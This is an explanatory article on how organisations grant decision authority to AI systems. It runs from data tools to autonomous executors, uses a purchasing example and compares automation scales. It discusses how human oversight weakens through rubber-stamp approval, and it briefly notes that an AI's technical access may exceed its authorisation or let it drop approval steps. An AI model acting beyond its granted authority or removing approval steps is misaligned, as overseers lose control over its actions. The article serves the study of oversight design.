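# Levels of decision-making authority for AI in organisations

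## What it means for an organisation to give an AI system authority

Decision authority is the right to settle a matter or act on it, which an organisation grants to someone working on its behalf. For example, a buyer may spend up to a certain sum, and a board may approve a merger. Organisations have mostly given such rights to people, but many now give some of them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The amount of authority varies so much that "we use AI in purchasing" could describe a sales forecast or a program that spends the company's money overnight.

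Six roles cover most of the range of authority an organisation can give an AI system. Researchers and standards bodies have arranged roles like these on numbered scales. A data tool supplies facts, scores or forecasts but proposes no course of action. An advisor sets out and compares options for a person to weigh before deciding. A recommender submits one specific decision for a person to approve, change or reject. A bounded executor acts within set limits on scope, money or time, without approval for each step. An autonomous executor chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal or policy that people have set. A governance participant has a formal place as an observer, advisor or voter in the body that sets the organisation's rules or direction.

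A manufacturer that must reorder a component can illustrate all six levels. It can buy from a cheap, slow supplier or a faster, more expensive one. Without any AI, the purchasing manager decides when to order, how much and from whom, and a clerk sends the order.

### Authority and capability

A clerk who has dealt with suppliers for years could read a supply contract, spot a bad clause and sign it, but company rules reserve that signature for the manager. The clerk has the capability to sign but lacks the authority. Capability is what someone or something can do, whatever the rules permit.

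*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this parallel to AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. On its account, a system's capability limits how much freedom a company could sensibly grant it. The company then weighs risk, accountability and reversibility, which is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action. It uses these to set an allowed autonomy level, the degree of independence the system has in a given use, which may be well below the limit set by capability. A system with very little capability can also have considerable authority. An old stock program that orders 500 units whenever the count falls below 200 spends money without being asked, while a far more capable language model in the same office may be allowed only to comment on drafts.

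Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe how a designer can vary an agent's autonomy without changing its capability. Their example agent gets the same request each time, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, but involves its user to different degrees. If this is possible, scores on capability tests cannot show how independently a system runs. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on such tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks.

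Authority also differs from how independently a system acts in practice. A system with authority over every order could still consult the manager about each one. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for supply chains, defining authority as which decisions a system may make and autonomy as how independently it makes them. In the paper's simulation, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the tiers furthest from the customer and hurt those closest. One simulation is limited evidence, but it does not support the idea that a more independent system is simply better.

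Even if the clerk is forbidden to sign contracts, one she signs on company stationery can bind the manufacturer if the supplier believes she has the right to sign. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and Nolo, a legal publisher, illustrates it with almost the same case. The doctrine has limits. In an exercise from Open Casebook, a site of law teaching texts, a petrol station attendant signs agreements in the owner's name. His signature probably binds the owner to a sale of two air fresheners, but probably not to a sale of the shop and its land.

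The same gap exists when an AI system has a login that can place orders but has been told not to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophic failure, warns that technical access may exceed authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. The manufacturer would be safer putting its spending limit in the ordering software as well as in the policy document.

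### The stages of a decision

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) take a decision to mean a commitment to action. For the manufacturer, the commitment comes when an order reaches a supplier, but there is work before and after that. Someone gathers information on stock, sales and prices, analyses it, chooses an order, approves it, acts by sending it, and later reviews how it turned out. Real organisations are messier than this, and Langley and colleagues argued against treating decisions as neat, separable events. The stages are still useful for dividing up work, because an organisation can give some of them to a system and keep the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly treats authority as attaching to a particular action, such as proposing, executing, approving or stopping. It is therefore not much use to ask how much authority a system has without naming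 the action.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argue that large organisations typically let the same people propose a decision and carry it out, but have others approve and monitor it, because the people who propose and carry out decisions there bear little of the loss when things go wrong. They allow that in a small firm a few people can handle all four steps if they also own most of the business, since they then bear most of the loss themselves.

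That alternative is not open to an AI system, because it owns nothing and loses nothing when the components arrive late. Software takes no favours from suppliers, but someone can still set it to the wrong goal, such as minimising price when the factory needs delivery by Friday. Fama and Jensen's reasoning seems to support a separate check at least as strongly for a machine as for a salaried buyer.

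The six roles take up different stretches of the process:

- The data tool gathers information and does part of the analysis: it turns sales records into a forecast and stops there.
- The advisor completes the analysis by comparing courses of action.
- The recommender goes on to choose, though its choice has no effect until a person approves it.
- The bounded executor runs from gathering to acting. Its approval comes in advance, in the form of a limit.
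- The autonomous executor covers the same stages with fewer fixed steps, and takes on some of the reviewing, since it must compare results with its goal and adjust.
- The governance participant joins in approving, and what it helps to approve is the rules under which everyone else orders components.

### Formal and real authority

A list of stages shows where a decision belongs under the rules, but control of it may lie elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their account, how the two separate depends on who has the information.

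In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project. Each of them may or may not find out what the possible projects are worth, and finding out takes effort. A superior who has found out picks the project she likes best. One who has not accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind pick could easily be worse. Write p for the chance that the superior is informed, q for the chance that the subordinate is, B for the profit from her best project, and α for the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff is then:

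p × B + (1 − p) × q × α × B − the cost of her effort

Suppose the purchasing manager is the superior and a recommender is the subordinate. She has time to examine 20 of every 100 orders properly, and the system has a proposal ready for 90 of every 100. She controls the 20 orders she examines. For another 72 (0.8 × 0.9 × 100), she signs the system's proposal. The remaining 8 orders don't go out because neither she nor the system has an answer. If she stops examining orders altogether, the system's proposals settle all 90 orders that go out. She still signs each of them, so she keeps all her formal authority but has no real authority.

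A manager need not be lazy to sign without checking. If α is 0.95, doing so earns 95% of the best available profit and saves her the work. But α may change. For example, one supplier's quality might slip when the system holds no data on quality, and a manager who no longer checks has no way to notice. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that push superiors towards this position, including urgent decisions and too many subordinates. For AI, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats as an open question how many agents one expert can oversee without undue fatigue or too many errors.

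In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving up control has a benefit, because subordinates work harder on proposals when they don't expect to be overruled. An AI system doesn't need that incentive, so Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model around the human's effort. In their simplest worked example, a person working alone always finds an option, assumed here to be worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. The organisation then adds an AI system that finds the best option 70% of the time, and gives it the final say. The person puts in less effort and finds an option in only 30% of cases. The organisation now gets 70% of the best option's value from the system and about 7% from the person (0.3 × 0.3 × 80%), a total of 77%, compared with 80% without the system. A fairly good system can therefore leave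 an organisation worse off if people try less hard, though this is a calculation, not an observation of any workplace, and it depends on effort falling that steeply.

Real authority can also shift before anyone submits a decision for approval. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI decision support and argues that a system can gain real authority by setting the menu of options and framing the trade-offs, even where managers keep the final signature. An advisor that ranks the two suppliers by unit price and puts delivery times in a footnote has largely chosen the cheaper one. Even a forecast of 1,200 units instead of 800 mostly determines the size of the order. Trumpler and colleagues go further and count interpreting operational information as a form of delegated authority.

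The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, holds that a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force. In 2017 the force deployed a tool that classified people as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, although the EDPS gives no figure for how often.

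Human approval is better judged by what the approver could do if something were wrong than by how often they approve, because a manager who checks every order and finds it sound signs as often as one who never looks. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* regards approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the proposal or refer it to someone more senior. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the person needs competence and time.

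### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in an AI system's actions. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody is ready to intervene in individual cases.

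Aghion and Tirole do not use phrases such as "on the loop", but they compare much the same arrangements: prior approval, overruling afterwards at a cost, and no overruling at all. The second arrangement limits the superior's control in a way that "on the loop" tends to hide, because a superior who must pay to reverse a decision will do so only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. Suppose that a supplier charges 500 euros to cancel an order. A manager who discovers that another supplier would have saved 300 euros will let the order stand, but she will cancel it if the saving is 2,000 euros.

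The phrases fit executors and recommenders best, since a person who only reads a forecast still makes the whole decision. They also describe the formal arrangement, which may differ from practice. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a governance document may place a person in the loop while the actual workflow gives that person limited time and information, leaving them with formal authority but not much real authority.

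### The reorder in six versions

The table shows the manufacturer's reorder under each role. The columns for deciding and acting record formal authority, but a different person or system may hold real authority in any row.

| Role | What the system does | Who decides | Who acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data tool | Forecasts demand for the component | The purchasing manager | The clerk | The purchasing manager |
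| Advisor | Compares the two suppliers on price, delivery and risk | The purchasing manager | The clerk | The purchasing manager |
| Recommender | Drafts one order, ready to send | The purchasing manager, who approves, changes or rejects it | The clerk, after approval | The purchasing manager, who approved it |
| Bounded executor | Places orders up to 10,000 euros each and 50,000 euros a month | The system within the limits; the purchasing manager above them | The system within the limits; the clerk above them | The purchasing manager, who set the limits |
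| Autonomous executor | Runs the stock to a service target, such as having the component available on 98 working days in 100 | The system, on timing, quantity and supplier; the operations director, on the target | The system | The operations director, who set the target and authorised the system |
| Governance participant | Votes on purchasing policy, such as how far to depend on one supplier | The purchasing committee, in which the system has one vote | The staff and systems that order under the policy | The committee's human members |

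The company is responsible to the supplier in every row. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, has drafted a template law on contracts made by automated systems that countries can choose to enact. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under an optional article, a supplier that had never shipped the manufacturer more than 400 units could not rely on an order for 40,000 from the manufacturer's system if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew or should have known this.

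Someone inside the company has to choose the names in the last column. The names change as the system's role grows because the likely mistakes change too. Zheng and colleagues expect that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures will come more often from poor design or specification than from poor execution. A shortage under the autonomous executor may therefore result from a badly chosen target, and the person to ask about it is the director who chose that target. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system has a vote. If the human members of the committee split evenly and the system's vote passes the policy, no human majority supported it, yet all the human members still have to answer for it, including those who voted against it.

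## How the scales are built and what they rank

On one widely used scale of automation, a computer at level 4 suggests a course of action. On the scale for cars, a level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions. On a recent scale for AI agents, a level 4 system works alone and stops only for approvals. The meanings differ because each scale ranks something different, such as how much choice a person keeps or which tasks a machine performs.

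### Ten ways to divide a choice

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. They described ten ways to divide a decision between the person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the levels, and the table uses their wording. Its last column applies each level to the manufacturer's component order.

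| Level | What the computer does | The component order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager does everything herself |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every workable supplier and quantity |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows her three possible orders |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 800 units from the faster supplier |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the order once she clicks "approve" |
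| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the order at 5 p.m. unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the order and emails her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It sends the order and reports it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges that necessary | It sends the order and reports only those it rates as unusual |
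| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | It runs purchasing and she has no say |

The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the manager sees fewer and fewer options. An order she ignores never goes out at level 5 but does at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she hears afterwards, so a company that moves its system from level 7 to level 9 loses some oversight of the system without giving it any new right to order.

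Sheridan and Verplank did not treat level 10 as the goal. For undersea work, they thought the most reliable approach was to add modest computer help and leave planning and decisions to people, at least at first. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

### Four functions with separate ratings

Parasuraman and colleagues rate four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. They do this because a single number from 1 to 10 cannot describe a system that does one part of a job on its own and leaves the next to a person.

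The old stock program that reorders at a fixed count rates high on acquiring information and on implementation but does almost no analysis. A language model that compares suppliers and drafts an order rates high on analysis and fairly high on selection but implements nothing. Neither system is more automated overall. One system clearly outranks another only if it rates at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. Anyone who wants a single score in other cases has to decide how much each function counts.

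Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model to help designers choose what to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work and does not merely replace it, so designers should first consider how a given level affects people's workload, their awareness of the situation, their tendency to overtrust the machine and the skills they may lose. Reliability and the consequences of a bad decision are further criteria. Those consequences therefore affect which level a designer should choose, but they are not part of how the level is defined.

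### Driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016:

- **Level 0, no driving automation.** A person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The car controls either steering or speed, and the person does the rest.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The car controls both, while the person watches the road throughout.
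- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The car does all the driving in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must take over when it signals.
- **Level 4, high automation.** Within its set conditions the car also copes with its own failures, for example by stopping safely, so nobody has to take over.
- **Level 5, full automation.** The car can do all this anywhere a human driver could reasonably drive.

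The driving automation scale ranks cars by who steers, who watches the road and who deals with problems. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the car can drive. No level covers the choice of destination, so a level 5 car is working correctly even if it takes its owner to the wrong town because she typed the wrong name.

A bounded executor resembles a level 3 car if it relies on the manager to take over unusual orders, and a level 4 car if it can handle them safely by itself. But purchasing has no exact equivalent of a car pulling over, because a system that holds back a doubtful order may leave the factory without parts.

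### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role of their user, who may be a person or another AI agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day. Giving it many more tools would increase its agency, but it would have less autonomy if it kept asking for feedback.

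Their example agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The request about the economic impact of generative AI runs through all five levels:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. When she opens a search engine the agent suggests queries, and it summarises a report if she clicks a button. It takes no action that she has not requested or approved.
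- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which she edits directly. She gives it the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. When it meets a paywall, she tells it to skip the article. She can take over its work at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for her views on which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may have no way to edit its output or take over. If she wants to see the research questions before it looks at any data, she asks it to redraw the plan.
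- **Level 4, approver.** The agent shows her its plan but does not seek feedback. She has listed in advance the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a site. It picks the datasets itself and proposes a bullet-pointed report for her to confirm, where a level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report she wanted.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent produces the whole report and works around any obstacle. She can read a log of its activity, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

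Approval comes halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale but near the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's, because their level 4 user approves only a few actions and the agent decides the rest. It therefore matters a great deal which actions reach the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to stop a user who has lost interest from approving every request.

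They think the risks of level 5, where small errors can build up over many steps, may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed simulation or material so complex that a person's involvement would add mistakes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, along with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, they would need to renew the certificate.

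Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help people who combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer the group or find its errors.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang present "assisted evaluation" as an early idea for determining an agent's level. The tester first runs the agent without help. If it falls short of a set success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The least help that suffices indicates the level. An agent may fail the first round because its design makes it wait for approval, or because it is not good enough at the task. The score does not separate these causes, although the scheme depends on distinguishing autonomy from capability, so a tester would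 have to read the logs to tell which it was.

### Authority to start and reorganise work

Software developers now work with groups of AI agents that pass tasks to one another, so it matters who may create a task as well as who may complete it. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, separate four kinds of authority, which also apply to purchasing:

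- Execution is authority to carry out a task, such as sending an order.
- Decomposition is authority to break a task into smaller ones, such as splitting a large order between two suppliers.
- Initiation is authority to start a new task without an outside trigger, such as seeking a third supplier that nobody asked for.
- Reconfiguration is authority to change the collaboration itself, including who takes part and which constraints apply. A system with this authority could bring in another agent or drop an approval step.

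Hasan and colleagues build five levels from these. A passive tool (AL0) and a suggestive assistant (AL1) have none of the four, but the assistant offers suggestions that a person must confirm before use. A delegated executor (AL2) carries out assigned tasks within set boundaries. A proactive actor (AL3) can also break down its work and start sub-tasks within its assigned scope, though critical decisions still need human approval. An autonomous orchestrator (AL4) can start new tasks and reorganise the collaboration, while people supervise.

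Four yes-or-no authorities allow 16 combinations, and the five levels use only four of those combinations. For example, a planning system that divides a month's purchasing into jobs for the clerks can break down work but not carry it out, and it fits none of the levels.

In this model, an agent's level depends on the situation. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool in which AI agents act as a product owner, a developer and a quality tester. While the group writes requirements for new software, the product-owner agent is at AL2 because it produces the document, and the other two are at AL1 because they only comment. When the group ranks the requirements, the developer and tester agents rise to AL2 because each produces a list that contributes to the result. The example shows that the model can describe an existing tool, but it doesn't show that teams work better when they use the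 model.

### Five scenarios for the boardroom

*Toward Artificial Governance?* (Hilb, 2020) names five scenarios for AI on company boards: assisted, augmented, amplified, autonomous and autopoietic intelligence. The last term comes from biology, where an autopoietic system produces and maintains itself.

Ahdadou, Aajly and Tahrouch (2023), in *Unlocking the potential of augmented intelligence*, equate augmented intelligence with advisory intelligence and call it the second stage of AI in corporate governance. At this stage, directors use the system's expertise but keep their roles, whereas more autonomous systems could replace them. The legal scholar Florian Möslein also distinguishes between assisting, advising and autonomous systems in the boardroom.

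Hilb's five scenarios are possible futures for boards more than settings someone could select for a system. Hilb assesses whether automating board decisions is desirable for business, technically feasible and responsible towards society. All the scenarios concern important matters, so even the first may affect a company more than a program that fully controls its stationery orders.

### How the scales line up

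The table matches each scale to the roles used here and puts the two kinds of executor in one column. The matches are approximate, especially for Hilb, whose scenarios describe boards as a whole.

| Scale | Data tool | Advisor | Recommender | Executor | Governance participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | No match | Levels 2–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 6–10 | No match |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on information only | High on analysis, low on selection | High on selection, implementation only after approval | High on selection and implementation | No match |
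| SAE J3016 | Level 0, if the car gives warnings | No match | No match | Levels 3–4 (bounded), level 5 (autonomous) | No match |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 4, only for actions that need approval | Level 4 (bounded), level 5 (autonomous) | No match |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL0 | AL1 | AL1 or AL2 | AL2–AL3 (bounded), AL4 (autonomous) | No match, though AL4 can change some rules |
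| Hilb | Assisted | Augmented | No clear match | No clear match | Amplified, autonomous, autopoietic |

SAE levels 1 and 2 and the collaborator and consultant levels for AI agents do not fit in the table, because at these levels a person and a system work on the same task together. In driving, engineers call this shared control, as opposed to traded control, in which one party hands the task to the other. The six roles mostly describe handovers, so they are a poor fit for a manager and an agent who write a contract together and edit each other's sentences.

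The recommender is split in Hasan and colleagues' row because the product-owner agent ranks as an executor even though a person must approve its document. By the same logic, a system that drafts a complete order is an executor if the task is to write the order, but a recommender if the task is to buy the parts.

Hasan and colleagues compare their scale with Sheridan and Verplank's, matching AL2 to levels 5 and 6, AL3 to levels 6 and 7, and AL4 to levels 8 to 10. They offer the comparison only as a rough reference. A closer match seems unlikely because levels 8 to 10 mostly concern what the computer tells people, while an AL4 system stands out for its authority to reorganise the work.

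### Why the order is disputed

A list of AI roles ranked by importance may put a bounded executor below a recommender, just as most companies rank the clerk who sends orders below the consultant who advises the board. A list ranked by independence puts the executor higher, because it acts rather than only advising. In the grid below, the rows show how close a role is to the final act, and the columns show how important the matter is.

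| Closeness to the final act | Light matter: one component order | Heavy matter: a five-year supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Forecasts next month's demand | Forecasts demand for five years |
| Compares options | Compares suppliers for the order | Compares suppliers for the contract |
| Proposes a decision | Drafts the order | Proposes a supplier and terms |
| Acts | Places the order | Signs the contract |

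A system further down either column has more authority, and the system on the right of any row handles larger decisions. It is harder to rank two systems that differ in both row and column, such as one that places small orders and one that proposes a supplier for the contract.

Suppose that choosing the wrong supplier wastes 10% of the money spent. A bounded executor that spends its full 50,000 euros a month and always chooses wrongly wastes 5,000 euros a month, or 15,000 euros if the manager takes three months to notice. Now suppose that a recommender proposes the wrong supplier for a contract worth 6 million euros, with a one in four chance of leading the manager to choose wrongly. The expected loss is 150,000 euros (0.25 × 10% × 6 million), ten times the executor's. If she checks carefully enough to reduce the chance to one in fifty, the expected loss falls to 12,000 euros and the executor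 is again the more dangerous.

The order therefore depends on how much money is at stake and how well people check the AI's work, and the name of the role determines neither. How much a decision matters also depends on how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

A governance participant belongs on the heavy side because it helps set rules for many later decisions. How close it is to the final act depends on the committee. It is closer with a casting vote, which settles every tie, than with one vote among nine, which seldom changes the result.

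### The dispute over single ladders

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy as a design aid in its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board objected that the levels draw attention to the computer and away from the joint work of computer and operator. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may control some functions while the computer handles others. For example, the manufacturer's system might buy screws by itself but only suggest suppliers for motors, and an average of the two levels would not describe how it handles either purchase.

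Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2018 that even a good set of levels discards information. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in 2020 that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. A system could have a high degree of both if it sends hundreds of orders a day while the manager sets the rules, sees every order and can cancel any of them. Levels can also change while a system runs. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the history of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change.

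Advising and acting may also differ in kind. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) contrasts largely autonomous systems that sometimes ask people for help with advisory systems that contribute to a decision a person makes. Developers usually judge autonomous systems by measures such as accuracy. They also need to test an advisory system together with the person using it, because that person may misread a correct output. A company that lets an advisory system start acting on its own therefore can't rely on its old test results.

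Other proposals use more than one dimension. Shneiderman rates human control and computer automation separately, and *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, pursuit of goals and consistency over time.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues mathematically that the pattern of feedback also matters. Its theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents in which nobody can properly assign accountability, and it applies only if a feedback loop runs through both people and AI. In one modelled case, 20 officials and staff use four AI systems, including one that drafts policy. The officials review every output, but the systems receive no feedback from them within the same decision cycle. Without a loop, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are. But the officials' review is an assumption in the model.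 If they sign whatever the policy-drafting system produces, that system has considerable real authority over an important matter, even without a loop.

Defenders of levels reply that designers still have to decide how much to automate. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key part of that decision. Defenders also have some evidence that levels predict how people perform. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. But the critics Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that this trade-off did not appear among operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator.

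Levels are also short enough to put in a contract or a certificate, and they let an organisation track change over time, as the AI developer Anthropic does with its automation levels. The critics' case is strongest against a single number for a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues instead rate each function, and SAE rates each driving feature, so one car can have features at different levels. The manufacturer can usefully record that its system buys screws at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and suggests motor suppliers at level 4, but an overall level of 5.5 for purchasing would be useless to it.

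## AI as data tool and advisor

AI data tools and advisors leave every decision to a person, but they still carry risks. Both can change what the person decides, and people often get less from a machine's help than its accuracy would allow.

### From data to a figure

The manufacturer's data tool forecasts demand in three steps. An analyst chooses the data, a model calculates the forecast, and a screen shows it to the purchasing manager. Choices at every step affect how much she buys.

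Suppose the factory used 700, 720, 740, 760 and 780 units of the component in five ordinary months, and 1,700 in a sixth because of a one-off sale. The average is 900 units with the unusual month and 740 without it. The analyst decides which months to include, and the manager may not know there was a choice. Another choice is whether the model forecasts the most likely demand or a level that demand will exceed in only one month out of 20, which is more cautious and leads to bigger orders.

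Many data tools also compare a number with a threshold. Suppose the tool estimates the chance that each of 400 components will run out. It flags 60 of them if the threshold is 5%, and 12 if it is 20%. If the manager has time to investigate 15, she has to choose among 60 at the lower threshold, and at the higher one she isn't alerted to a component with a 19% chance of running out. Whoever set the threshold has largely decided what she will look at. A similar cut-off can determine whether someone gets a loan, which is why EU law sometimes treats a credit score as a decision in itself.

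How a tool displays its forecast also affects the decision. A manager who sees "900 units" will probably order about 900, but one who sees "between 650 and 1,150 units" has to consider whether a shortage would cost more than spare stock.

Researchers can measure how strongly a figure pulls someone by asking for an estimate before and after the person sees it:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

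If the manager expects to need 800 units, sees a forecast of 1,200 and settles on 1,000, the weight given to the forecast is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk in which the weight was about 0.54. Moving halfway is often sensible if the advice is independent and well meant. It becomes a problem when people give too much weight to a figure just because they saw it first, which psychologists call anchoring.

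Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. The experts did better overall with the system. Its estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own earlier estimate did, and more when they were short of time. Experts abandoned initially correct answers for wrong ones from the system at a rate of about 7%. Even a tool that only supplies numbers can therefore lead specialists into mistakes they would not otherwise make.

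### From figures to advice

An AI advisor might recommend the faster of two suppliers because the cheaper one, though it would save 2,000 euros, would take three weeks to deliver and the factory has stock for only 12 days. This recommendation includes a judgment about how to weigh money against delay, which the manager would have made herself if she had only a forecast. She also has to consider options the comparison leaves out, such as buying a small batch from the faster supplier and the rest from the cheaper one.

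INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of help among about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI system flagged critical moments without suggesting a move, much as a data tool would. In others, it revealed the best move. Seeing the best move improved players' choices at the critical moment, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Flags helped less at the critical moment but also improved the moves that followed. Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while weaker players needed more explicit help. The later mistakes happened because players had stopped working out the position for themselves, not because of bad advice, as the chess system was extremely accurate.

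AI advice can also lean in a consistent direction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study in which managers addressed a problem involving employee behaviour and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT were more likely to propose solutions based on control. In another study, in INSEAD Knowledge, researchers gave eight leading AI models the same dilemma about a colleague who seemed impaired while doing a critical job. Each model had its own tendencies, so a company that changes its model may get different advice about the same problem.

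To weigh advice, the manager needs to see its sources. If the advisor links its delivery estimate to the supplier's quotation, she can check the estimate in a minute without redoing the comparison. She also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, because "three weeks" could mean 20 to 22 days or 10 to 40. Finally, she needs time to check the advice and enough knowledge to notice what is missing, such as the supplier's habit of closing in August.

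### When a human final say improves a decision

Suppose the manager must decide whether to reorder this week, and an advisor answers yes or no. Write a for the share of cases in which the advice is right, c for the share of right advice she accepts, and w for the share of wrong advice she rejects. She can reach the right answer by accepting right advice, which happens in a × c of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a) × w. Therefore:

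Final accuracy = ac + (1 − a)w

Suppose an advisor is right in 90 of every 100 cases. If a manager accepts 90% of its right advice and rejects 40% of its wrong advice, she keeps 81 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones. Her accuracy is 85%, lower than the 90% she would get by always following the advisor. If she instead accepts 98% of the right advice and rejects the same share of the wrong advice, her accuracy is 92.2%, higher than the advisor's.

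Her final say helps when she corrects more wrong answers than she overrules right ones, or when (1 − a)w is greater than a(1 − c). With this advisor, someone who accepts 90% of right advice must reject more than 90% of wrong advice to improve on the advisor's accuracy. The condition gets harder to meet as advisors improve. If the advisor is right 99% of the time, a manager who overrules 1% of its right advice must catch more than 99% of its errors.

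General scepticism does not help either, because she has to be able to tell good advice from bad. If she rejects one piece of advice in five regardless of its quality, c is 0.8, w is 0.2, and her accuracy falls to 0.74.

A manager who catches the few expensive errors can be worth keeping in charge even if she lowers overall accuracy. The formula counts all mistakes equally, but an unnecessary order only takes up shelf space, while a missed one may stop the factory. The advisor can also be useful to a manager who is less accurate than it is. If she would be right only 75% of the time alone, the advisor has helped her to reach 85%, even though it would do better without her.

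The formula applies only to yes-or-no questions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases in their own words. One group saw diagnoses from the language model GPT-4 with its reasoning set out step by step, and 80% of these diagnoses were right. The radiologists followed over 90% of the right ones and rejected about 70% of the wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, those rates would give an accuracy of about 87%, better than the model. Here, radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one, and the model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

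### How well people use advice

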